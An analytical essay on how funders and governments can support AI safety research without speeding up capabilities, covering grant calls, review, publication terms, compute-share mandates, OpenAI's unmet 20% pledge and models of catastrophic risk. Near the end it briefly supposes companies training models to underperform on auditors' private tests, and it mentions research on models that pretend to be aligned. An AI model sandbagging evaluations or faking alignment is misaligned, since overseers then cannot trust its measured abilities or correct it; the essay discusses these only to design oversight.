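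The right type of funding can change as a field matures. For example, a foundation might begin with grants to develop several safeguards for open-weight models and a reliable way to attack them. Once experts trust the attacks, it could offer a prize for the safeguard that withstands them longest, and later pay small developers to use it. If it offered the prize earlier, the winner would probably be a safeguard that nobody had tried hard enough to break.

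## Writing the call, selecting proposals and checking results

Researchers shape their projects to fit a call for proposals, so careful wording can keep out a lot of capabilities work before anyone applies. The US National Science Foundation tried this in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20m call for safety research partly funded by Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures. The call covered any system that contains machine learning, from self-driving cars to medical software, and offered up to $1.5m per project.

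### What the NSF clause keeps out

NSF refused to consider proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety (its example was accuracy on standard tasks). It also excluded projects that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing safety, and all research on protecting systems from attackers.

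Suppose two teams working on self-driving cars apply. One wants to train a larger vision model that labels street scenes correctly 98% of the time instead of 95%. The team argues that a car with better vision will crash less. That is probably true, but the whole gain in safety comes from higher accuracy, so the clause excludes the project.

The other team wants to build a detector that makes a car slow down when it encounters something unlike anything in its training data. The team states how often the car must do this and in what conditions, and plans to test the method on a real car. While building the detector, the team expects to learn which pictures are most useful for training a network, which could halve the cost of training any vision model. NSF could fund this project because the safety gain comes from the detector, not from cheaper training.

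The clause therefore stops people from presenting capabilities work as safety work, but it lets through real safety work that also speeds up capabilities. Reviewers can catch the street-scene project by asking whether it would still improve safety if the system's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. To catch the detector project's side effect, they would have to ask who else would want the results. Applicants can also dispute what counts as a safety metric. The street-scene team could apply again, measure only how well the system recognises pedestrians, and claim that this is a safety metric.

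NSF didn't tell its reviewers to look for side effects. Every proposal needed four sections, covering the system's learning components, the reasons for the safety plan, the plan itself, and how the team would validate it. Reviewers assessed those sections and applied NSF's two standing criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society. NSF counts "increased economic competitiveness of the United States" as a benefit to society, so a reviewer could even have counted cheaper training in the detector project's favour.

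A funder could close this gap by requiring a fifth section in which applicants explain how their methods might improve general performance or make it cheaper to achieve, who would use them for that, and how soon those people would have found them anyway. An assessor needs this information for a break-even estimate, and the applicants usually know more about it than anyone else.

### What NSF funded

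In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9m to 11 projects. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems and other automatically controlled systems, and only two are about generative AI. The University of Virginia's project tests self-driving software in rare but realistic situations until it fails, then corrects it. A project led from the University of Illinois would help autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles, which would make them safer but also more useful. Most of the projects look unlikely to bring AGI closer, because their subjects are so different from the leading language models. For the same reason, they may do little about the misaligned future systems that worry Open Philanthropy.

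In February 2025 the grant holders met a wider group of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), explains that most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods and related fields, so the organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language. They also named other areas as critical to safety, including "enhancements to foundation models aimed at improving factuality and logical reasoning". Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, and every company that makes them is trying to improve their reasoning. NSF's own clause would probably exclude a proposal that relied on better reasoning alone.

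Participants' definitions of safety ranged from a car never breaking the speed limit to a system in which "bad things do not happen". They made attacks on AI systems one of their four main topics, although NSF had excluded such research from the call. Adding this topic was sensible, since work on resisting misuse tends to do little for capabilities. *Science of Safe AI* sets out a research agenda and doesn't assess what the first grants achieved, so it gives no evidence on whether the clause worked.

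### How other funders word their calls

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund whose backers include several AI companies. *Our priority research areas* defines the fund's scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. For the 2025 round, *How to apply* lists five selection criteria. A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team should be able to deliver it. None of the criteria mentions effects on capabilities. Under "actionable", AISI asks applicants to consider the needs of industry, which may favour work that companies would fund anyway.

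AISI's smaller Challenge Fund deals with that last problem directly. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to the fund for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This counterfactual test applies only to the research as a whole, so a project could pass it and still give capabilities teams something they would not have found for years.

More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project's first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 proposals were shortlisted and 60 were funded. One funded project shows that the criteria can miss work that may also advance capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible models they will produce. The Stanford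 optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned models. The team will also test whether a change to the model's attention mechanism can "speed up convergence and improve performance".

Anyone who trains large models would like them to converge faster. The project may still be well worth funding, and AISI's reviewers may have considered this side effect in private, but the published criteria didn't require them to.

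Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, a call of about $40m in 2025, sets out no general rule on capabilities either. It controls what it funds mainly by subject, listing 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and setting a higher bar for three. The favourites include experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. The areas with a higher bar include the design of more transparent kinds of language model, where a successful design might also be more capable. The call tells applicants in that area that their proposals "don't have to be competitive with the main paradigm", which gives them less reason to pursue performance. But a list of subjects can't exclude every side effect. Another favourite area includes research on drawing out a model's full capabilities, which helps with testing dangerous models but can also make safe models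 easier to sell.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, comes closest to a clause on side effects in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. One suggested topic is whether researchers can "differentially improve defensive skills while minimally improving offensive ones". In cybersecurity, for example, skill at detecting threats may mostly help defenders, while skill at evading detection mostly helps attackers. Not every grant has to address this topic, and it concerns misuse more than general progress. Other funders could still ask each applicant to name one ability the project should improve and another it should leave unchanged, then measure both.

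Funders also differ in who selects proposals. NSF ran the review and made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe. In the Alignment Project, each backer, including the AI companies, may score applications by its own criteria. AISI puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6m, about a fifth of the £27m total. These companies are well placed to notice when a finding would improve their products, but they also have a reason to welcome it. A pooled fund could ask AI companies to comment on proposals and leave the scoring to others.

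### Asking applicants about side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika include a 15-question questionnaire with their advice on the ratio of safety to capabilities. They wrote it for researchers assessing their own safety papers, but a funder could put the same questions in an application form. Eight of the questions cover how the work would reduce existential risk. One of these is whether the method makes a system less useful, which matters because companies under pressure may then refuse to adopt it.

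Six more questions deal with capabilities. The most useful asks researchers to describe a way their own work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks" (existential risks). Another asks them to explain why the work improves safety more than capabilities. The other four are checkboxes, covering for example whether the work helps with general goals such as efficiency or planning, or whether it improves safety only through other capabilities. A final question leaves space for doubts and explanations.

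Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including two they had helped write. One of those two introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for moral and immoral actions. The other introduced Outlier Exposure, a method that trains anomaly detectors on many kinds of unusual input so that they recognise kinds they haven't seen before.

| Question | Jiminy Cricket | Outlier Exposure |
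|---|---|---|
| Why does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It mostly reuses existing games, so it adds little for people building stronger agents | It introduces no fundamentally new machine learning technique |
| How might it speed up capabilities or increase risk? | The team's code lets the language model GPT-2 produce text more efficiently | It might improve "active learning", in which a model chooses what to learn from, or help dictatorships watch people |
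| Does it help general goals such as efficiency? | Box left empty, because similar tools already existed | Box left empty, because the two fields had shared few ideas so far |

The Jiminy Cricket answers show why it is worth asking researchers about side effects. The researchers knew that their project on morality in text games had also produced faster software, which nobody would guess from reading a proposal. The answers also show a weakness of the method, because a funder who only counted ticks would miss this effect. The researchers admitted that their code "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the efficiency box empty because the extra effect was small, and explained this at the end of the sheet.

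They did much the same for a paper on adversarial training, which attacks models during training to make them harder to fool. Other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but the box was left empty because that work wasn't part of the paper. Each decision is reasonable, but together they leave the person answering to decide which side effects count. For a mathematical paper on why AI systems tend to seek power, the answer on speeding up capabilities was "N/A".

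No money depended on these answers, but an applicant who expects to lose a grant by being honest will write less. A funder should therefore state in the call that it won't reject a proposal just for admitting a side effect. It should not accept "N/A", and should judge a side effect more harshly if a reviewer discovers it than if the applicant discloses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, which is another reason not to turn the boxes into a score. Where a prototype exists, the funder can also ask for measurements, such as the method's effect on general capability tests.

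### Outside reviewers and a paid opponent

NSF usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Specialists in the applicant's own field can judge whether a method will work, but they may be no better than the applicant at predicting how another field would use it. A funder could therefore pay one more person to argue against each promising proposal. This person would spend a day writing the strongest case that a capabilities team would want the results, and the panel would read both that case and the applicant's reply.

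The Alignment Project's timetable has room for this. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, who doesn't sit on the panel that then assesses the proposals. Paying an opponent for one day's work on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, at an assumed fee of £600 a day, would have cost about £61,000, or 0.2% of the fund.

The people who best understand a method's commercial value work at AI companies, but showing them an unpublished proposal could cause the speed-up the funder wants to avoid. Former employees also know how developers train models, and they are safer reviewers because they have less to gain from an applicant's idea.

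Someone who is paid to find a danger will nearly always find one, so the panel also needs to know how large the danger is. The opponent should say which teams would use the result, roughly how much it would help them, and how long they would otherwise take to find it. If the funder keeps these predictions and checks them a few years later, it can learn whose warnings to trust and whether its panels have been too strict.

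### Payment, publication and licences

AISI pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that the funders may end a grant or ask for a partial refund if a project can't be completed. Staged payment also lets a funder respond to a side effect, provided that grantees have to report it. For example, a team working on optimisers could report after six months how much faster training had become. If the speed-up exceeded an agreed limit, the team and the funder would decide what to test and publish next before the funder released more money.

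Paying in arrears is hard on small organisations, which have to cover salaries before the money comes. AISI previously paid grantees only when their projects were complete, and introduced monthly payments to ease the problem. Milestones can also make science less open, because a researcher who is paid for hitting a target has less reason to report a failed experiment or follow up a surprising result. A better milestone is a completed and fully reported experiment, whatever the result.

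Limits on publication cost more. These are the main options:

| Term | What it can prevent | Cost to open science |
|---|---|---|
| Short review before publication | Accidental release of a useful training method | A few weeks' delay, and some self-censorship |
| Publishing the safety result without the part that improves performance | Direct copying | Other researchers can't fully check or repeat the work |
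| Sharing only with approved researchers | Use by most capabilities teams | People without connections lose access, and findings may leak anyway |
| Licensing code or models for safety work only | Open commercial use of that code or model | Honest users face paperwork, while others can rewrite the code from the paper |

A short review before publication should be enough for nearly all projects. The funder might have 30 days to object, after which the researchers could publish without its permission. If it did object, an independent panel would decide, and any restriction would end after a year unless the panel renewed it. For the Alignment Project, AISI expects to settle publication limits case by case, depending on who provides the money. This approach is flexible, but a doctoral student who needs papers to graduate should know the rule before applying.

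Withholding findings also distorts the evidence that funders rely on. If grantees publish every safety gain but withhold the larger side effects, safety research will look less harmful than it is. When a panel restricts a finding, the funder should still announce that it exists and roughly how large the effect is.

Licences can help a safety method spread as well as restrict it. Alignment Project grantees own what they invent, but they give the funders a free worldwide licence that the funders can pass on to others. If a grantee later started a company and charged high prices for a safeguard, AISI could still let other developers use it. The licence doesn't stop grantees from selling the same invention to a capabilities team. To prevent this, a funder would need to add a restriction to the grant agreement, and some universities would probably refuse to sign an agreement that included one.

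Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may receive investment in return for shares instead of a grant. AISI notes that these projects may have to protect commercial information. This secrecy harms open science just as much, but it protects the investors' money and does not by itself slow capabilities.

### Following up the results

NSF requires a report every year, a final report within 120 days of a grant's end, and a summary for the public. Researchers who don't deliver them face delays to their other NSF funding. The reports, which also go to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, cover what the team did, who took part, and what it published or made. They are a good way to find out whether grantees did the work, but they come too early to reveal most side effects. For example, Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, and ChatGPT, which was trained using RLHF, came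 out in 2022.

A programme may have closed by the time its side effects appear. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentioned plans for a second round of the Alignment Project. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A funder can set money aside for later checks at the start. One per cent of NSF's $20m would have been $200,000, enough for an outside evaluator to review the grants after two years and again after five.

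The evaluator should first find out whether developers use the results. NSF said it would consider its programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Annual reports from grantees can't establish whether developers can do this, so the evaluator would have to ask developers which methods they run on released products, what those methods replaced, and how they know the methods work.

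It is harder to find out whether capabilities teams use the results. Suppose an evaluator reads 50 of the 200 papers that cite a hypothetical project. Thirty use the project's method for safety, 15 only mention it, and five use it to train models more cheaply. Those five matter only if someone has adopted what they describe, so the evaluator should look for their methods in current models and ask how soon the teams would have thought of them anyway. AI companies keep much of their research secret, so a sample of papers will miss some of the use. Interviews with former engineers could fill part of the gap.

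Recording where people go to work is also useful, above all for training programmes such as MATS. Most programmes would use a survey, but the people who don't answer can change the result completely. If 100 people finish a course and 50 reply, of whom 40 work on safety, two on capabilities and eight on something else, the organisers could report that only 4% of respondents went into capabilities. But if all the non-respondents did too, the true figure would be 52%. Checking public career profiles would reduce this uncertainty cheaply. The survey should also ask what work people do, because a "research engineer" at an AI company could work on either safety or capabilities.

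Even a complete record doesn't show what the funding changed, since some people would have joined an AI company without it. Funders can compare grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project, for example, funded 60 projects and shortlisted 41 others that it didn't fund. If researchers from the unfunded projects move into capabilities work as often as the funded ones do, the grants probably aren't the cause. The comparison is rough, because the successful applicants were presumably stronger and the groups are too small to reveal modest differences. But it takes little work if the funder asks all shortlisted applicants at the start whether it may contact them later.

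### Signs that a programme has drifted

A safety programme can turn into a capabilities programme through a series of small decisions that each seemed sensible. Staff can watch for these signs:

- New calls list general abilities, such as better reasoning or factual accuracy, as safety topics in themselves.
- Progress reports lead with speed, cost or accuracy, and the safety measurements arrive late.
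- More and more applicants claim to have no side effects, and nobody challenges them.
- Renewals go to projects that companies already want to pay for.
- Product teams take up the results much sooner than safety teams do.
- Most reviewers are former grantees, or work for companies that would profit from the research.
- People whom the programme funds move into capabilities work more often than similar people whom it turned down.

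Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, companies may adopt a safeguard quickly because it also makes their product faster, and the public is then safer sooner. The funder should therefore decide in advance how much drift it will accept. It could have two outsiders read a sample of its grants each year and judge how many would still improve safety if the systems' general performance stayed the same. If fewer than three-quarters would, it could stop making new awards until it had rewritten the call. It should normally let existing grants finish, because those researchers are doing what the funder asked.

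## Requiring AI companies to pay for safety research

A foundation can influence only the researchers who want its money, and AI companies control far more computing power than foundations could buy. Gan cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares, which shows that the company spent $5.56bn on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. 25% of that would be about $1.4bn, compared with the $1.85bn that the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in the whole year. Governments could require companies to spend some of this money on safety, but a quota would also give companies a reason to call more of their work safety research.

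### Budget shares, levies, tax credits and compute shares

Gan reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget share is easy to state, requires more spending as a company grows, and lets the company choose between hiring people and buying chips. But a company could easily meet the requirement without spending more on safety, by counting legal advice or content moderation it already pays for as "ethical use".

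A levy on chips would fund safety research without letting AI companies choose the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. A levy of 1% on $100bn of chip sales would raise $1bn, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Whoever spent that money would have the same problems selecting projects as other funders. Scientists and hospitals that buy the same chips would pay too, unless the law exempted them.

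A tax credit rewards safety research instead of compelling it, but much of the money can go to work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company spends $100m a year on safety, and a 30% credit persuades it to spend $120m. The government gives up $36m in tax to get $20m of extra research. If the credit covers only spending above the previous year's level, it costs $6m. Either version gives the company a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research, since relabelling $50m of it would earn another $15m.

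The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requirements based on computing power instead of money. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. They could also donate the safety portion to outside non-profits. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The group wants strict limits like these by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and a trial with a safety minimum of 5–20% before then.

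The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute set aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used for ordinary capabilities research. Safety research would then account for half of the effective compute still advancing capabilities. A required compute share also obliges a company to use the chips even if its safety team has run out of good experiments, so a minimum that rises faster than the team can plan may waste compute.

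### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known voluntary commitment of this kind. In July 2023 it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the "Superalignment" team that was to use it.

Every source who spoke to Fortune (2024) said the team never received anything close to that amount. One source said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but Quartz, summarising Fortune's report, says that OpenAI's vice president of research repeatedly turned the team down. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into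 other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Quartz's request for comment, so outsiders can't check how much the team received. If the schedule was vague enough, though, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without clearly breaking its promise.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and 20% of the original amount is then 1.25% of the total. A law should therefore set a share of current computing power, measured every quarter, and specify the consequences for a company that misses it.

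### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

A chip levy makes computing power more expensive for every developer, whereas a subsidy makes it cheaper for some. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how such price changes affect safety when developers are racing. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves its chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone:

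performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how efficient a developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

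If computing gets cheaper and a developer uses c times as much of it for both purposes, the developer's odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When developers are alike, cheaper computing therefore makes AI safer if θ is below α/β, but only faster and more dangerous if θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. In that case, doubling both amounts raises a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to about 83% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 74% if θ is 2.

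A chip levy works in the opposite direction. If θ is high, the levy makes AI safer even if the government wastes the revenue, but if θ is low, developers cut back on safety, and the research the levy funds would have to make up for that. Governments have no established value of θ to rely on. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so a levy is hard to justify by its effect on prices alone.

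A large enough subsidy to one AI developer makes the chance of disaster as low as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This works only if the company cares about winning and not about performance for its own sake. A smaller subsidy can increase the chance of disaster by intensifying the race.

Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always right either. If one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the worried developer than the rival. If it is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often reduces safety. When the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. That developer no longer has to skimp on safety to keep up, and the careful one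 won't skimp much even if it falls behind.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. The subsidies in their model come without conditions, although they suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper computing in return for a promised level of safety. They report that in an earlier model by The Anh Han and colleagues, taxes on unsafe development and rewards for safe development can both lower risk, but taxes, unlike rewards, can hold back innovation too much. While so little is known about θ, rewarding safety work is safer for a government than giving a favoured company cheap computing, provided that someone can verify the work.

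### Who should give up the computing power

A company that has to do more safety research must take the chips from something else. Gan models a single company under a regulator, during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At first the company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The monthly danger of losing control of AI for good is:

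danger = (risk from using current models + risk from each step up in capability × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and a larger stock reduces all later danger by the same proportion. The regulator wants to minimise total risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value they would have got from AI services over the 18 months. It also can't delay any level of capability by more than a year, in case a rival overtakes.

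Suppose customers provide all the extra computing power, and the split stays the same throughout:

1. The customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. They lose more than a fifth of their computing but only 11.5% of its value, because Gan assumes that people give up their least valuable uses first.
2. The safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so knowledge accumulates about 36% faster.
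3. The danger added up over the whole period falls from 1.39 to 0.86. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total danger), so it drops from 75% to 57.7%.

Timing matters too, though less than the amount. If the company puts more than a third of its computing into safety at the start and gradually returns to 5%, the risk falls to 51.0% with the same loss to customers. This is because early knowledge gives protection for longer, and computing is worth less to customers while the models are weaker. Gan also assumes that researchers learn as much from a given share of computing at the start as at the end, when the company has eight times as many chips. If safety research needs large amounts of computing, doing more of it early helps less.

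The company could instead take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so each percentage point moved from capability research to safety removes 25% more danger than a point moved from customers. It also exposes people to each generation of risky models for longer and delays the finished system by about three days per point.

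How much customers lose from that delay depends on how many of the chips they can use once capability research ends. If they can use all the chips it releases, their share rises to 95%. They then lose a lot from the delay, and would lose less if the chips for safety research came from their share from the start. If they can't use more than their original 45%, they lose little from the delay, and it is better for them if the chips come from capability research. Customers are better off with the second option only if their final share is below 63.5%.

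| Who gives up computing power | Risk with constant shares | Risk with more safety early |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | – |
| Customers only | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| Customers and capability research, if customers can't use the released chips | 54.8% | 50.1% |

Capability research also becomes the cheaper source of computing if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of the value of their services. By then customers have so little computing left that each further cut hurts them badly.

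All these percentages follow from assumed inputs. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". The group also supposed that a regime of safety checks could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is, so he partly assumes that safety research works well. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, early spending on safety would leave it at 58.1% instead of 51.0%. If the risk started at 25%, early spending would reduce it to 13.8%. The comparison between customers and capability research hardly changes in these tests, so it is a better guide to policy than the risk figures.

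### Not knowing whether safety work advances capabilities

A legislature has to set a compute share before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan compares 13 possibilities to test how much this ignorance worsens the outcome. In some, safety research is less productive, or its results protect less well against stronger models. In three, safety research also speeds up AI, and each unit of safety computing advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does, the same rate the AI Futures Project assumes.

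The regulator chooses one fixed split that it can afford in all 13 cases. Gan then measures how much higher the risk is than under the best split for the true case. The difference is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases without a capabilities externality, but reaches as much as 5.90 points in the other three.

If productivity were a quarter of what was assumed, the chosen split would leave a 96.8% risk of catastrophe instead of 58.1%. But the best affordable split would be almost the same, so knowing the true productivity would not have changed the regulator's choice.

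By Gan's formulas, a capabilities externality would bring the finished system forward by about six days under the chosen split. Customers would then get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator that knew this could have demanded more safety research for the same loss to customers. With this side effect added to the main scenario and nothing else changed, the risk is 58.7%, and an informed choice would have reduced it to 53.2%. The side effect itself raises the risk by only 0.6 points, so most of that difference comes from the regulator not demanding more safety research.

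Someone who sees no benefit in customers getting stronger models sooner will find the 5.90 figure less important. The exercise also assumes that the regulator could have learned the truth perfectly and at no cost. Still, it gives governments a reason to pay for studies of side effects before raising a compute share, and to write the law so that the share can be changed later.

### What companies report

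Gan's starting split is an assumption, and the published figures vary. He cites these estimates and accounts:

| Company and period | Share of computing spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025, from its accounts | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
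| Anthropic, first half of 2026, from its accounts | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The differences matter because, in Gan's model, capability research is the cheaper source of safety computing when it uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's figure is just below 64% for 2025 and above it for 2026. Both figures include free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety research, so the share for capability research could be under 64% in both years.

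Gan gives another reason to take Anthropic's extra safety computing from capability research. Anthropic tells investors that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply, and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". So it presumably values research more than the sales it gives up to do it, partly because it wants to stay ahead of competitors. A regulator that also cared about catastrophe would cut that research before rationing customers further.

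Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week of 2026. If research uses nearly three-quarters of the company's computing, safety's share of the total is about 4%, close to the 5% in Gan's model. Bengio and colleagues' target applies to budgets and includes ethical use. If a government applied it to research computing, Anthropic would have to increase safety's share more than fivefold.

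### Checking what companies call safety research

The 6% figure depends on labels that Anthropic's staff applied as well as they could. The company runs its chips as a single pool, and it plans and assesses their use "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It has no regular accounts of safety computing for an auditor to check, so a law would first have to require companies to keep them.

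Outsiders can't classify a company's research from its published work. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 company papers mainly by title and abstract, and had to correct their count after a software error left out relevant papers. They also couldn't see unpublished research, which companies may keep secret because it makes their models more capable as well as safer.

The AI Futures Project expects that even a regulator with full access would struggle to identify safety research, because most research mixes safety with capabilities and the company understands it better. It would have auditors check whether companies publish the work rather than whether it is really safety research. A company that secretly used its safety computing to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough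 to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities. Companies would publish results and code, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors would see the original records, decide on further exceptions, and make sure companies published any advance in capabilities. The minimum could rise to 25% once the system was producing mostly safety progress.

Publication discourages deliberate cheating but makes accidental side effects worse. If a safety team discovers a cheaper way to train models, every developer can use it. Companies may also keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which makes the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this second problem and proposes an alternative: auditors would confirm that the work is about safety and estimate how much the company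 would gain from any capability findings, and the regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This is harder to do than requiring publication, but it makes more sense for findings that could speed up the whole field.

If a company's reported safety share doubles in the quarter when a rule takes effect, but the same teams are running the same kinds of experiments, the company has probably only relabelled its work. To detect this, auditors could classify a random sample of the company's work from the year before the rule, then apply the same definitions to work done after it.

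Auditors could also check compliance by measuring how fast a company's capabilities advance. By Gan's formula, a company that cuts capability research from 50% to 40% of its computing should advance about 11% more slowly. If it advances at the old speed, it may be continuing some of that research under another name, although a good new idea could also mask an 11% slowdown. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% limit, progress should fall to about a third of its former speed, before counting side effects, so a violation would be much harder to hide. The group wants auditors to test unreleased models, using some questions that are kept private. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the same kind of task and reviewing the company's research records.

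Auditors can see some uses of computing more easily than others. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites, and monitoring chips can help verify rules about large training runs. But a training run to make a model more honest may look just like one to make it better at programming. To tell them apart, an auditor has to read the code, the data and the researchers' plans. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes auditors who work inside companies with the access of a privileged employee, along with protection for whistleblowers. AI systems could do some of the reading, and auditors could erase the systems' memories afterwards to protect trade secrets.

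Even the share used to serve customers needs checking, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, count that as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of how customers use their models.

Six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for independent auditors, but only to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't specify how much computing should go to safety research or who should give it up. A government that wanted those auditors to check whether companies use a required share of their computing for safety research would have to give them access to workload records and the authority to reject how a company labels its work.
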